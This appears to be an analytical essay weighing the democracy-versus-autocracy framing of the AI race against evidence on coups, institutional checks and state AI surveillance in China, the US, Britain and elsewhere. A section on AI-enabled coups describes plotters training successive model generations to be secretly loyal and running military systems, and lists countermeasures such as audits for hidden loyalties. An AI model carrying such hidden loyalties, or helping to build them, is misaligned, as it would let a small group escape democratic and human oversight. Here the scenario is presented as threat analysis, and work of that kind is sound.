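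This objection weakens the comparative claim less than it may seem to. The claim is about forms of government, so it allows for countries that change theirs. If a country's courts lost their independence and its police then began using AI to track the opposition, the outcome would match the claim's prediction.

Backsliding is a bigger problem for the strategic claim, because the policies this claim supports benefit particular countries for years. A data centre built under one government is still there under the next. Someone who wants the United States to lead because it is a democracy therefore has to expect it to remain one for as long as the lead matters. A supporter of the strategic claim can reply that China is already an autocracy, whereas an American autocracy is only a possibility. That is a fair reason to prefer an American lead, although it becomes weaker as an American autocracy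 becomes more likely.

Dall'Agnola's subject also complicates the claim that regime type causes states to use AI differently. If technology helps weaken democracy, then the use of AI also affects regime type. A researcher who finds repressive AI in countries that have recently become less democratic would have to check whether the AI or the decline came first.

AI companies may also have a narrow idea of the democracy they are defending. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes how AI labs have funded research that equates democracy with deliberation and sortition, the selection of citizens by lot to discuss policy. It argues that these are only one part of how a healthy democracy works. A company with this idea of democracy could run good citizens' panels on chatbot behaviour while the country's courts and elections deteriorated.

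### Whether the winner would stay democratic

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that winning a race to artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) could itself end democracy in the winning country. They accept, for the sake of argument, the main premise of those who want America to race, that the first state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage over every other state, including nuclear powers.

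They then argue that the advantage would belong to a small group within that state, such as one company, the leader of a government project or part of the national security establishment. If the group's system could defeat China's armed forces, it could presumably defeat any force at home that tried to stop the group. A coup would become far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of the few people in control.

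Racing makes this worse because developers have to work quickly, in secret and without public input. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, and working out those principles takes time and openness. They also doubt that any design would be enough, because constitutional government works by limiting power, and effective limits on a power this great are hard to imagine.

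The argument depends on the premise that AI will bring a decisive military advantage. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, can reject the conclusion, but must also give up that advantage as a reason for racing. Someone who believes in the advantage will find the conclusion harder to reject. Even if the argument holds, it doesn't refute the claim that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable to one dominated by China or Russia. Katzke and Futerman accept that claim, "assuming the US maintains this character", but doubt that it would.

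Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives a more detailed account of how a small group could seize power in either a democracy or an autocracy. The group could replace soldiers with obedient machines. The head of an AI company could also order its AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. Each generation would build the same loyalty into its successor until some of the models were running military systems. The plotters might not need many of them, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army could not intervene.

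The best reply to Katzke and Futerman also comes from Forethought, a research organisation, which thinks governments and developers can greatly reduce this danger. Armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Developers could train models to follow the law, audit them for hidden loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent bodies. Forethought designed these measures for democracies in particular, and if they work, a democracy could win the AI race and remain a democracy.

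The reply has two weaknesses. First, Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, and that military competition could rush AI into use before the safeguards are ready. Second, the risk of a coup is highest when one project is far ahead of all others, including those in its own country, so a government that merged its best AI companies into one secret project to beat China would create the conditions for a coup.

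*Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that exclusive access would not last, because it predicts that other companies, and eventually makers of openly available models, will match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos. But as those abilities spread, a smaller group can carry out a damaging attack on a country's infrastructure at an opportune moment, which makes some kinds of coup easier.

### Civilization and race

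Other critics think the frame can carry much older ideas about China. McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) examines how American media, officials and executives talk about an AI arms race with China. McInerney followed news alerts on the subject in 2022 and 2023, analysed the language of the coverage, and found that it often presented the contest as a clash between two incompatible civilizations.

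US Air Force general Richard Moore said in 2023 that American military AI would be more ethical than that of rival countries because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass." Another commentator traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and remarked on the "docility" of Chinese citizens. Both remarks are about culture, while the comparison between democracies and autocracies is about institutions. Attributing Chinese surveillance to Confucius doesn't explain why Taiwan, which shares much of that heritage, is a democracy.

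McInerney connects this language to the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of being overrun by people from Asia, and to the American panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s. Japan was a democracy and an American ally. If it could still alarm Americans so much, their alarm about China may not come entirely from China's form of government.

Suspicion of a state can also spread to people. In 1982 two Chrysler workers in Detroit beat to death Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, and blamed him for layoffs they associated with Japanese carmakers. In 2018 the Trump administration began the China Initiative to counter economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. A programme aimed at Chinese espionage might well charge more people with ties to China, but the magazine also found that the initiative had widened to cover almost any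 case with a Chinese connection.

Such language has continued. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) collects reactions to R1, the model that China's DeepSeek released in January 2025. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, told investment analysts that "we are at war with China". Some supporters of the contest use the word "civilizational" themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race* approvingly quotes a writer on the "profound moral and civilizational questions" at stake.

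McInerney's examples show that this rhetoric exists among influential people, but a selection of pertinent articles cannot show how common it is. The paper also calls criticism of the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarian structures and state violence legitimate, so it does not deny that regimes differ. Defenders of the frame can point out that Cohen and Fontaine's club included Japan, South Korea and India, and that Amodei considers the Chinese people the most likely victims of their government's AI. These points are a good defense of people who talk about courts and elections, but not of General Moore.

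Even careful users of the frame can treat China as a single actor. Whittaker and colleagues object that this erases resistance inside the country, where gig workers have spoken out about their conditions and people publicly debate facial recognition in housing complexes. These examples suggest that the government faces some pressure, though they don't show that Chinese citizens can vote out the officials who install the cameras.

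Separately, some critics argue that the frame does harm even where it is accurate, because talk of a contest can speed up AI development and discourage cooperation however badly China's government behaves. Transformer says the race narrative crowds out useful regulation and undermines cooperation between the US and China. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) accuses the US government and large technology companies of using fear of China to persuade Americans to support an unregulated expansion of AI.

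## The reply that institutional checks make the difference

Defenders of the comparative claim can accept nearly everything the critics have documented. A democracy and an autocracy may buy the same cameras, run the same face-matching software and employ officials equally tempted to misuse it. The two states may still differ in who can refuse permission for the system, find out what officials did with it, order them to stop and remove them from office.

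Sania and colleagues do not rule out this reply. They studied six systems, including American licence-plate readers, a welfare-fraud algorithm in Amsterdam and the police platform in Xinjiang, but left the study of features that might prevent authoritarian practices to later research. Democracies and autocracies may still differ in those features. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's, after a series of bias audits, but one case is weak evidence for a general theory.

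### Before use: laws and purchases

A legislature can forbid a system, and a city council can refuse to pay for it. These checks work only if agencies must ask permission before buying a system, and if the politicians they ask understand the request and are free to refuse it. Amsterdam came close to meeting these conditions. In tests, the developers found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people without Dutch citizenship or with non-Western nationalities. The city disclosed the results of its pilot, and outside evaluators examined the system.

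American licence-plate readers spread without any comparable decision. Flock Safety, a private company founded in 2017, has installed roughly 90,000 of them in about 6,000 municipalities, according to *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* (Alston and Carugati, 2026). The first comprehensive state law on such readers took effect only in March 2026. Homeowners' associations and businesses also buy the cameras, so nobody votes on the network as a whole.

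China also limits what government bodies may do with personal data. *Authoritarian Privacy* (Jia, 2024) points out that democracies are not the only countries with privacy laws, and China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers the state as well as companies. The draft barred government bodies from handling more data than their legal duties required, according to DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021). But those duties are broad, and the final law lets an agency use people's data without telling them if telling them would hinder its work, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Data Protected PRC*. China has no multiparty elections for its legislature, so no opposition can win the votes to block a police system. The authorities never disclosed the results of the pilot in Xinjiang.

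### During use: warrants and audits

A warrant requirement makes investigators explain to a judge whom they want to search and why before they search. It works if the judge is independent and has enough information to question the request. Audits catch misuse that no judge approved, but an auditor needs accurate records and the power to act on them.

Democracies often fall short of these conditions. Police who search Flock's data must log their purpose, yet investigators found entries so vague that auditors could not tell proper searches from improper ones. The secret US court that supervises intelligence surveillance renewed its approval for the bulk collection of phone records more than thirty times, under fourteen judges, before the public learned of it in 2013. Britain has no specific law on facial recognition, and University of Essex auditors found that police operating camera vans had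 wide freedom to decide what use was proportionate.

In China, much of this supervision comes from higher up in the same hierarchy. Under the draft privacy law, if an agency broke the rules, a superior body would order it to correct itself and would discipline the officials responsible. The authorities have prosecuted government staff, including police, for leaking or selling private information. Such supervision can protect citizens from an officer who sells their records, but it offers little protection if the superior body ordered the surveillance.

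### After use: courts, the press and elections

Courts can compensate victims and forbid a practice, but only if someone knows enough to sue and judges agree to hear the case. Journalists need willing sources and legal protection for publishing what those sources say. Elections are a blunter check because voters must learn of the abuse, care about it more than taxes or crime, and have a rival party that would behave differently.

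Secrecy makes institutional checks harder to apply. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that congressional oversight of intelligence is weak partly because the executive has more information, and partly because members of Congress gain little from work that does not help their constituents. *Secrecy Surrogates* also describes federal courts and whistleblowers as only limited checks on the misuse of secrecy.

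Voters can also push a government towards surveillance. In *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism*, the political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Mattias Polborn present a model in which stronger electoral pressure to provide security can make a country less secure if the executive may choose any policy it likes. If the law explicitly limits the executive, the same pressure increases security. On this account, elections work better alongside legal limits than as a substitute for them.

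Chinese citizens do go to court over personal data. Lawsuits and complaints about facial recognition had helped bring about bans in some cities by early 2021, according to DigiChina. *China intensifies crackdown on misuse of personal data* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reports that prosecutors charged more than 5,400 people and filed 4,086 public interest cases over personal information in the first eleven months of 2025. Suing the state is much harder. Courts cannot hear administrative suits about defence or foreign policy and are reluctant to hear those about national security. Challenges to ordinary government actions seldom succeed.

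Hui Zhou has measured part of this gap by analysing 6,370 Chinese judgments in privacy cases, in ongoing research described in Freie Universität Berlin's *BCCN Talk* (2025). Plaintiffs in civil cases were significantly more likely to win against private defendants than against public ones. The 2021 law substantially raised their chances against private defendants but had no significant effect against public ones. Zhou concludes that in an authoritarian legal system, privacy law is mostly window dressing when the state is the offender.

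This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the judgments Zhou studied come from an official website, and Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) found in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* that cases had disappeared from it after publication. If officials removed judgments that embarrassed them, public bodies would seem to win more often than they did. Second, Zhou's data cover only one country. Governments have advantages in court in democracies too, so establishing how much of the gap is due to authoritarian rule would require a matching study of, say, German or American judgments.

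### An illustration: when misuse pays

To illustrate deterrence with invented numbers, suppose a police official gains 10 by using a face database to track a political opponent, and loses 50 if someone exposes the misuse. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the official's expected net gain is 10 − 50*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 20%.

Now suppose exposure takes two steps. There is a one-in-two chance that someone outside the agency sees evidence of the search, and then a one-in-two chance that this person can get a court or a newspaper to expose it. Together these give a 25% chance of exposure and an expected loss of 12.5, so the official is better off obeying the law. Officials can change that calculation without any change to the rule against tracking opponents or to the penalty for breaking it:

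- **Secrecy.** If vague logs or classified files halve the chance that an outsider sees the evidence, exposure falls to 12.5% and misuse pays. Investigators sometimes build a second trail of evidence to hide the fact that a lead came from surveillance, which keeps the original search out of court records. Companies' trade secrets can likewise prevent defendants from examining the software used against them.
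- **Buying data.** An agency that buys location records from a broker can avoid applying for a warrant, so no judge sees the request. If this cuts the chance of outside discovery from 50% to 30%, exposure falls to 15%. Alston and Carugati describe how US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, largely through purchases, obtained driver location data covering cities with about 75% of the American population.
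- **Rules on who may sue.** American courts can turn away people who cannot prove that a secret programme watched them in particular. If the chance of getting from evidence to exposure falls from 50% to 20%, the overall chance drops to 10%.

A legislature could raise the penalty. If the chance of exposure is 10%, a penalty of more than 100 would deter the official again. But an emergency can also raise the gain. If tracking the opponent is worth 20 instead of 10, a penalty of 50 deters the official only when the chance of exposure is at least 40%.

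An autocracy can also punish misuse, perhaps more harshly than a democracy would. If the loss from being caught is 500, a 2% chance of exposure cancels a gain of 10. That may deter a policeman who sells data for his own profit, but it won't deter one who tracks a dissident on the party's orders, because the people who could punish him want it done. The institutional reply is most persuasive about misuse that rulers want, because exposing it depends on people they don't control.

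### Two models of restraint and repression

Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, gave a more formal version of this argument. In their model, a ruler chooses a legal or illegal policy, and officials then decide how much effort to put into carrying it out. Officials who carry out an illegal policy risk punishment if the ruler later loses power, so they put less effort into it. The ruler may then prefer a legal policy because officials will carry it out better.

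Regular elections make a change of ruler more likely, and independent courts and a free press make later punishment more likely. Dragu and Polborn therefore expect the law to restrain democratic rulers more than authoritarian ones, other things being equal. This depends on officials fearing punishment, which is one reason Anthropic worries about automated enforcers.

Officials also have to guess what their colleagues will do. If everyone works hard for the ruler, the ruler probably stays in power and nobody is punished, but the ruler is more likely to fall if everyone holds back, which gives each official a reason to hold back too. In one numerical example, officials put an effort of 2 into a legal policy. For an illegal policy, the same penalties can produce an effort of either 1.88 or 0.59, depending on what officials expect of each other. When effort is 0.59, the ruler obeys limits over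 a range about eleven times as wide as when it is 1.88. So a country with strict penalties on paper can restrain its ruler less than a country with milder ones.

*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2021) models a contest between an authoritarian government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, meaning surveillance, censorship and other steps to stop opponents from organising, and the opposition chooses how much effort to put into organising. Better technology makes both repression and organising easier.

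The government always represses more as technology improves, because repression becomes easier and it expects a better-equipped opposition. The opposition faces opposing pressures, because organising becomes easier but is also more likely to be stopped early.

In Dragu and Lupu's worked example, with technology at level *t*, the government's effort is *t*²/(1 + *t*²), which is also its chance of stopping the opposition early. The opposition's effort is *t*/(1 + *t*²), which is also its chance of success if it gets organised. When *t* rises from 1 to 2, the government's effort grows from 0.5 to 0.8 and the opposition's shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4. The government's chance of falling drops from 25% to 8%. When technology is at a low level (*t* below about 0.58), improvements help the opposition on balance, so early optimism about the internet and later pessimism could both have been right.

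China's experience fits this only partly. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that incidents of public dissent in China have kept rising even as digital control has deepened. Many of these protests concern unpaid wages, seized land or pollution. Scattered local protests don't refute the model, because its prediction is about organised groups that could threaten the government. But the nationwide protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022 are harder to reconcile with confident claims about technological control.

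The model contains no courts or elections, so it cannot directly compare democracies with autocracies. Dragu and Lupu suggest that law could enter it by making preventive repression harder, which should lead to less repression and more open dissent. Better technology has the opposite effect, so a democracy that leaves its checks unchanged while surveillance gets easier should expect more surveillance. Even if legal constraints made repression harder as fast as technology made it easier, that would not be enough in this model, because a government also represses more when its opponents find it easier to organise.

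### What the reply supports

The institutional reply supports the comparative claim only if the checks cover the tool, rely on accurate information about it and protect the people it is used on. Whether these conditions are met varies within a country. A city welfare office that publishes its test results may meet all of them, while an intelligence agency spying on foreigners may meet none. If the reply is right, democracies and autocracies should differ most in policing and administration at home, and least in secret work abroad.

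The checks also have to last. Alston and Carugati argue that corrections to surveillance usually come late and apply only to future collection, so agencies keep the data they already hold. But when a court protects privacy too much, later governments can easily undo the mistake. Errors in favour of surveillance therefore accumulate even if courts and legislatures err equally often in both directions.

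Gratton and Lee (2022), in *Liberty, Security, and Accountability*, model a faster route, in which voters in a crisis choose a government that breaks constitutional limits in return for economic security. That government can then manipulate information, which makes it harder for voters to remove, sometimes permanently. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues that rulers accepted checks because they needed citizens as soldiers and educated workers, and that automation could reduce both needs.

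Even strong and lasting checks would not establish the strategic claim, which requires that a democracy can stay ahead and that other countries will adopt its rules. Checks also take time, and a government that skips audits to keep its lead weakens the checks that were supposed to justify that lead.

A country that buys AI from a democracy also doesn't acquire that democracy's institutional checks. Carrozza and colleagues think AI surveillance may do the most harm in countries that are becoming authoritarian and can now buy systems they could never have built. If such a government bought its cameras from an American company instead of a Chinese one, the country's own courts and newspapers would still have to catch the misuse. A democracy could try to prevent that misuse by attaching conditions to sales or supporting those courts and newspapers, and it doesn't need the world's most capable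 AI to do either.

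## Surveillance: how far democracies and authoritarian states differ

If courts, elections and a free press restrain governments, that restraint should be easiest to see in domestic surveillance. The size of the difference between democracies and autocracies depends on what researchers measure. Democracies are about as likely as autocracies to own AI surveillance tools, and the laws on using them are often weak in both. But China and the established democracies differ greatly in what happens to the people under surveillance.

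### Which governments have the tools

The best-known count of countries using AI surveillance comes from *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) by Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Feldstein searched news articles, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries for three kinds of system: facial recognition; "smart policing" software, which analyses data to guide investigations or predict crime; and "smart city" platforms, which connect large numbers of cameras and sensors to a control centre. At least 75 countries were using one or more of them.

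Feldstein found AI surveillance in 75 countries, and advanced democracies were the most likely to have it. He found it in 51% of advanced democracies, 41% of weaker democracies, 41% of autocracies that hold elections and 37% of closed autocracies.

Feldstein's 2022 update, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, raised the count of countries using AI surveillance to 97, of which V-Dem classified 52 as democracies. Part of the increase may come from a broader definition, which also covers automated monitoring of social media. The 2022 figures give the proportion of democracies among countries using the tools, whereas the 2019 percentages gave the proportion of each kind of country that used them. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether the gap between regimes grew or shrank.

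Biometric Update's *Smart city projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* describes a study of camera systems in those countries, published in March 2026 by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre. The countries include Egypt, a long-standing autocracy, and Senegal, where the opposition won the presidency in 2024. All 11 had help from Chinese technology companies. The researchers found similar risks in every country, and almost none had a law specifically about public cameras, facial recognition or AI.

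### What a count of countries leaves out

Feldstein's figures of 51% and 37% don't show that democracies use surveillance more heavily, as a critic of the frame might conclude, because his index recorded only whether there was documented evidence of a system in a country. In 2017 Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a showcase system with better cameras and a control centre. One such town is enough to put a country on an index like this, and China is also counted only once.

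Feldstein also did not try to separate lawful from unlawful surveillance, so a camera that helps police find a murderer counts the same as one that helps them find a dissident. Buying a system also does not mean that it works. Pakistan's government installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, and crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. A smart-city project in Kenya had barely started after thirteen years.

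Even as a measure of ownership, the index probably favours the conclusion that democracies own more. Rich countries can afford more technology, and many of the richest are democracies. Fewer than a quarter of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa were using AI surveillance, which Feldstein attributes mainly to their lack of technology. Reporters can also discover police purchases more easily where the press is free. Feldstein left out Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan because the evidence was only anecdotal, though he left out Peru and Hungary for the same reason.

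In the 2019 paper, Feldstein argued that autocratic and semi-autocratic governments are more prone to abuse AI surveillance than democratic ones, and that the quality of a country's governance matters most in determining whether its government uses the tools for repression. The 2022 update focuses mainly on 67 "swing states", which combine democratic and autocratic traits, and 44 of them already had AI surveillance. Feldstein thinks the danger in these states is acute because courts and legislatures are already weak, although civil society groups still have room to object.

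The counts show that AI surveillance is not limited to dictatorships, but they provide little evidence about the comparative claim, which is about how and why governments use these tools.

### Six systems compared

Sania and colleagues studied six individual systems rather than counting countries. They followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. They relied mostly on public sources, which they examined in July and August 2025, including audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism.

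Four of the systems belong to countries that V-Dem and Freedom House rated as democracies:

- **Flock Safety's licence-plate readers** in the United States.
- **Live facial recognition vans**, which British police use to look for suspects in public places.
- **SlimmeCheck**, Amsterdam's algorithm for detecting welfare fraud.
- **Lavender**, which the Israeli military has used to identify suspected militants in Gaza.

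The other two are the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang, and Sfera, which began as a facial-recognition payment system for the Moscow metro.

Sania and colleagues took six characteristics of authoritarianism from earlier research and looked for features of each system that could contribute to them. They expected these features to "vary significantly" between regimes. The table shows where they found at least one such feature.

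| Characteristic | Systems in democracies | Systems in autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity: more power to use or threaten force | Flock, British vans, Lavender | IJOP, Sfera |
| Accountability erosion: weaker oversight | Flock, British vans, Lavender | Sfera |
| Symbolic safeguards: rules that nobody really enforces | Flock, Lavender | None |
| Information control: invasive monitoring, or control of information channels | None | IJOP, Sfera |
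| Anticipatory repression: coercion before anyone acts | None | IJOP, Sfera |
| Boundary control: categories that exclude or harm certain groups | Lavender, SlimmeCheck | IJOP |

Human review of the targets generated by Lavender, an Israeli military AI system, is an example of a symbolic safeguard. The Israeli military said that analysts checked whether each target met the criteria in international law. According to investigative reports, analysts spent only 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, although the system had a 10% error rate. In Russia the gap is in the law itself, since a 2022 statute on biometric data exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement.

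The study concludes that regime type "does not fully account" for the presence of such features. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but it is much weaker than saying regime type makes no difference. Bernard (2026) points out in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* that information control and anticipatory repression turned up in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones. The table therefore shows a pattern by regime type, and it is roughly the one a defender of the comparative claim would predict.

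Six cases are too few to put much weight on that pattern either. Sania and colleagues found less information about oversight and safeguards for IJOP, Sfera and Lavender than for the others, so an empty cell may only mean that outsiders lack the information. With one system per country, the comparison also can't separate the effect of the regime from the effect of the system's purpose. A welfare office and a security bureau would use AI differently even under the same government.

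To be included, each system had to involve surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and have enough documentation in English. A search limited to such systems was likely to find worrying features, and it can't show how common those features are in government AI generally.

The comparison's biggest limitation is that it deliberately ignores scale and impact. "Boundary control" covers both Amsterdam's biased welfare algorithm, which never got beyond a pilot, and a Chinese platform that picks out Uyghurs for detention and re-education camps. Both are discriminatory, but a government choosing which country to trust with a surveillance system would also want to compare their scale and impact.

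### Flock's cameras and the Xinjiang platform

Sania and colleagues call Flock's network the most fragmented of the six systems and IJOP, the Xinjiang platform, one of the two most centralised.

A licence-plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate into text and stores it with the time and place. Anyone who can search the records of enough readers can work out where a driver has been. The businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens who buy Flock's readers own the resulting data and generally get no legal or ethical training. The network also connects to state databases and to the FBI's National Crime Information Center. Investigators have repeatedly found errors and outdated entries in national police databases, which make officers more likely to stop the wrong person.

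Nobody is clearly in charge of this network. Flock can't detect abuse by its users, according to Sania and colleagues, and a homeowners' association has little reason to look for it. Informal sharing lets one agency get data that the law bars it from collecting itself. The study cites a 2025 report by the news site 404 Media about a Texas police officer who searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. If one town cancels its contract, the thousands of others in the network continue to operate.

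The Xinjiang Public Security Bureau developed IJOP, with help from private companies, to combine information about the region's Uyghur population. The platform collects biometric and medical records, utility use, phone locations and digital communications, as well as data from sources far removed from policing, such as second-hand car sales. The cameras that feed it run algorithms for recognising Uyghur faces. Officials can also enter reports about residents' religious activities, such as donating to a mosque or preaching without permission.

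The cameras use advanced computer vision, but investigators found that the part of IJOP used to help decide whom to detain relied on simple rules instead of machine learning. Related software in Xinjiang counted facial expressions and even changes in skin pores as signs of guilt. A better algorithm would not necessarily help the people it flags, because a rule that marks mosque donations as suspicious can work as its designers intended.

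The study attributes "widespread data integration" to both systems, and in both, police can search records that people never expected them to see. The systems differ in what the authorities want. In Xinjiang the official purpose was to monitor an ethnic group, while the Texas officer was one person using a network that its owners sell for solving crimes. This difference offers Flock's defenders only limited reassurance, because a government that wanted to track its opponents' cars would find most of the equipment already in place.

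Surprisingly, Sania and colleagues found more public detail about the technical design of IJOP, the Chinese platform, than about the design of Flock's American system. Investigators have exposed much of how IJOP works, while commercial secrecy protects Flock's system. So people in a democracy cannot always find out how the systems used to watch them work.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

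In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined two sets of Chinese records to test whether facial recognition helps an authoritarian government keep control. From a database of news reports, they took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, consisting of protests, political demands and threats. From nearly three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, they picked out 28,023 that police and other security bodies had awarded to facial-recognition companies.

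They first examined whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time, and controlled for changes that affected the whole country in the same quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem mostly to have been reacting to it.

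Something else, such as rapid economic change, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather to help predict unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather on a particular day, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but it is unlikely to affect police purchases of facial recognition in other ways. When the researchers used only the unrest predicted by these conditions, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

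It is harder to find out whether the technology reduces unrest. Police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. The economists instead measured how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in places with different amounts of the technology. Where police had an average amount, weather one standard deviation better for protest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more of the technology, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. Where they had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the increase was smaller by at least half.

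AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect of this kind. That makes it less likely that the main result only reflects prefectures with more AI being richer or better run. But the main estimate is not very precise. It is statistically significant at the 5% level or only at the 10% level, depending on which local conditions the economists control for.

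These results are compatible with the rising number of protests that Carrozza and colleagues describe, because facial recognition can prevent some protests even as anger over wages or land causes more. Beraja and colleagues do not think that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and Carrozza and colleagues stress that the Communist Party still depends heavily on neighbourhood committees and local officials.

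The study also offers some evidence on Anthropic's fear that repression may no longer need human enforcers. In the year after police bought facial recognition, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. The technology replaced some people on patrol, but police still needed people to analyse the results.

Unrest also benefited the companies. Those that won their first police contract after unrest broke out produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so political control at home was helping to create an export industry.

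None of this shows that a democracy would behave differently. American police departments relied heavily on facial recognition to identify suspects after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and cameras may well discourage riots in democracies too. Testing the comparative claim would require studying both kinds of state.

### Who buys surveillance AI

The same economists came closer to such a test in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, and the United States was second with 215. The economists counted buyers as mature democracies if they scored at least 7 on Polity, a democracy scale that runs from −10 to 10, and grouped weak democracies with autocracies.

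Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18.2 import deals each for surveillance AI, compared with 8.5 for the other group. But they are also richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind, so the economists compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in products associated with other advanced fields, such as robotics and genomics. The comparison adjusted for the size of each economy and the distance between buyer and seller.

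The abstract states that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI", but this is true only relative to their other purchases. For the other technologies, they were about 4 percentage points less likely than other countries to have a trade link with a given exporter. For surveillance AI, the gap was only about half a point, so the two groups were about equally likely to buy it.

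China and the United States differ more clearly as sellers of surveillance AI. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell it to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a comparable mature democracy, although the margin of error is wide. American exports showed no such tendency. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had restricted their own sales, but these policies don't seem to explain the difference, because the pattern existed before the first of them in 2018.

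The timing of purchases is the best evidence that regime type affects what governments want. Beraja and colleagues found that in autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a roughly 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI that year. They found no such increase in mature democracies. When they pooled other advanced Chinese technologies, they found no increase in any country group.

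The trade data behind this result leave out everything that a government buys from domestic companies, so an American city that buys Flock cameras after a riot does not appear. Mature democracies with their own surveillance industries could be responding to unrest without importing anything. The result also matters for the democracy-versus-authoritarianism frame because it separates weak democracies from mature ones. If weak democracies behave like autocracies in this respect, a coalition of all democracies would include many of the governments it was meant to guard against.

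Countries in the less democratic group that bought more surveillance AI from China during years of unrest also saw larger falls in the fairness of their elections and the freedom of their media. Of the 21 that bought an above-average amount, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. The economists don't claim that the technology caused these differences. They think a government trying to tighten control does several things at once, and they found that such governments also imported more Chinese weapons.

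The decline was about as large when these countries bought from the United States, although that estimate is less certain. This weakens the case for replacing Chinese suppliers with American ones to protect democracy abroad, because it gives little reason to think that repressive governments behave better when they buy American cameras. The choice of supplier may still matter for other reasons, such as espionage.

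### American and British policing since the counts

The United States and Britain have both expanded surveillance since Feldstein's update. Flock's license plate readers and Britain's facial recognition vans are still spreading to new users or areas, as are the Chinese and Russian systems that Sania and colleagues studied. Israel may have stopped using Lavender, its AI targeting system.

Thirteen local police forces in Britain use vans with cameras that scan the faces of people walking past. Software compares the faces in real time with a list of people the police are looking for. The government expanded the programme in August 2025, and by December the vans had reached Hampshire and the Isle of Wight. The programme grew even though problems with the technology had been published. British forces have been fairly open about testing, and outside evaluators have examined the London trials. The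 study cites a BBC report that an early system wrongly matched about 2,000 people with possible criminals at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff.

In the United States, the most contentious new use of surveillance is immigration enforcement. In July 2026 Bernard described recent scrutiny of tools that developers were building to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) choose whom to deport. Federal agents also obtain licence-plate data through local police. Sania and colleagues cite a 2025 CalMatters investigation which found that California police were sharing such data with ICE and the Border Patrol in violation of state law.

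Immigration is also where American practice comes closest to detention without trial. ICE can hold people in civil custody while it tries to deport them, even if they have not been convicted of a crime. Many of them cannot vote, so they depend on courts and other people's votes for protection. They can still challenge deportation before a judge, which distinguishes them from Uyghurs flagged by IJOP. But AI that finds more people faster will put more of them into a system with weaker protections than the criminal courts offer.

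### Protest, detention and people without a vote

According to a policy brief from the German research institute IDOS (2025), authoritarian governments use facial recognition to suppress dissent and control minorities, while the problems in democracies are weak legal oversight and companies that pass data to the police. This common contrast fits China and Britain well, but it is too simple for many countries in between and leaves out some of what democracies do.

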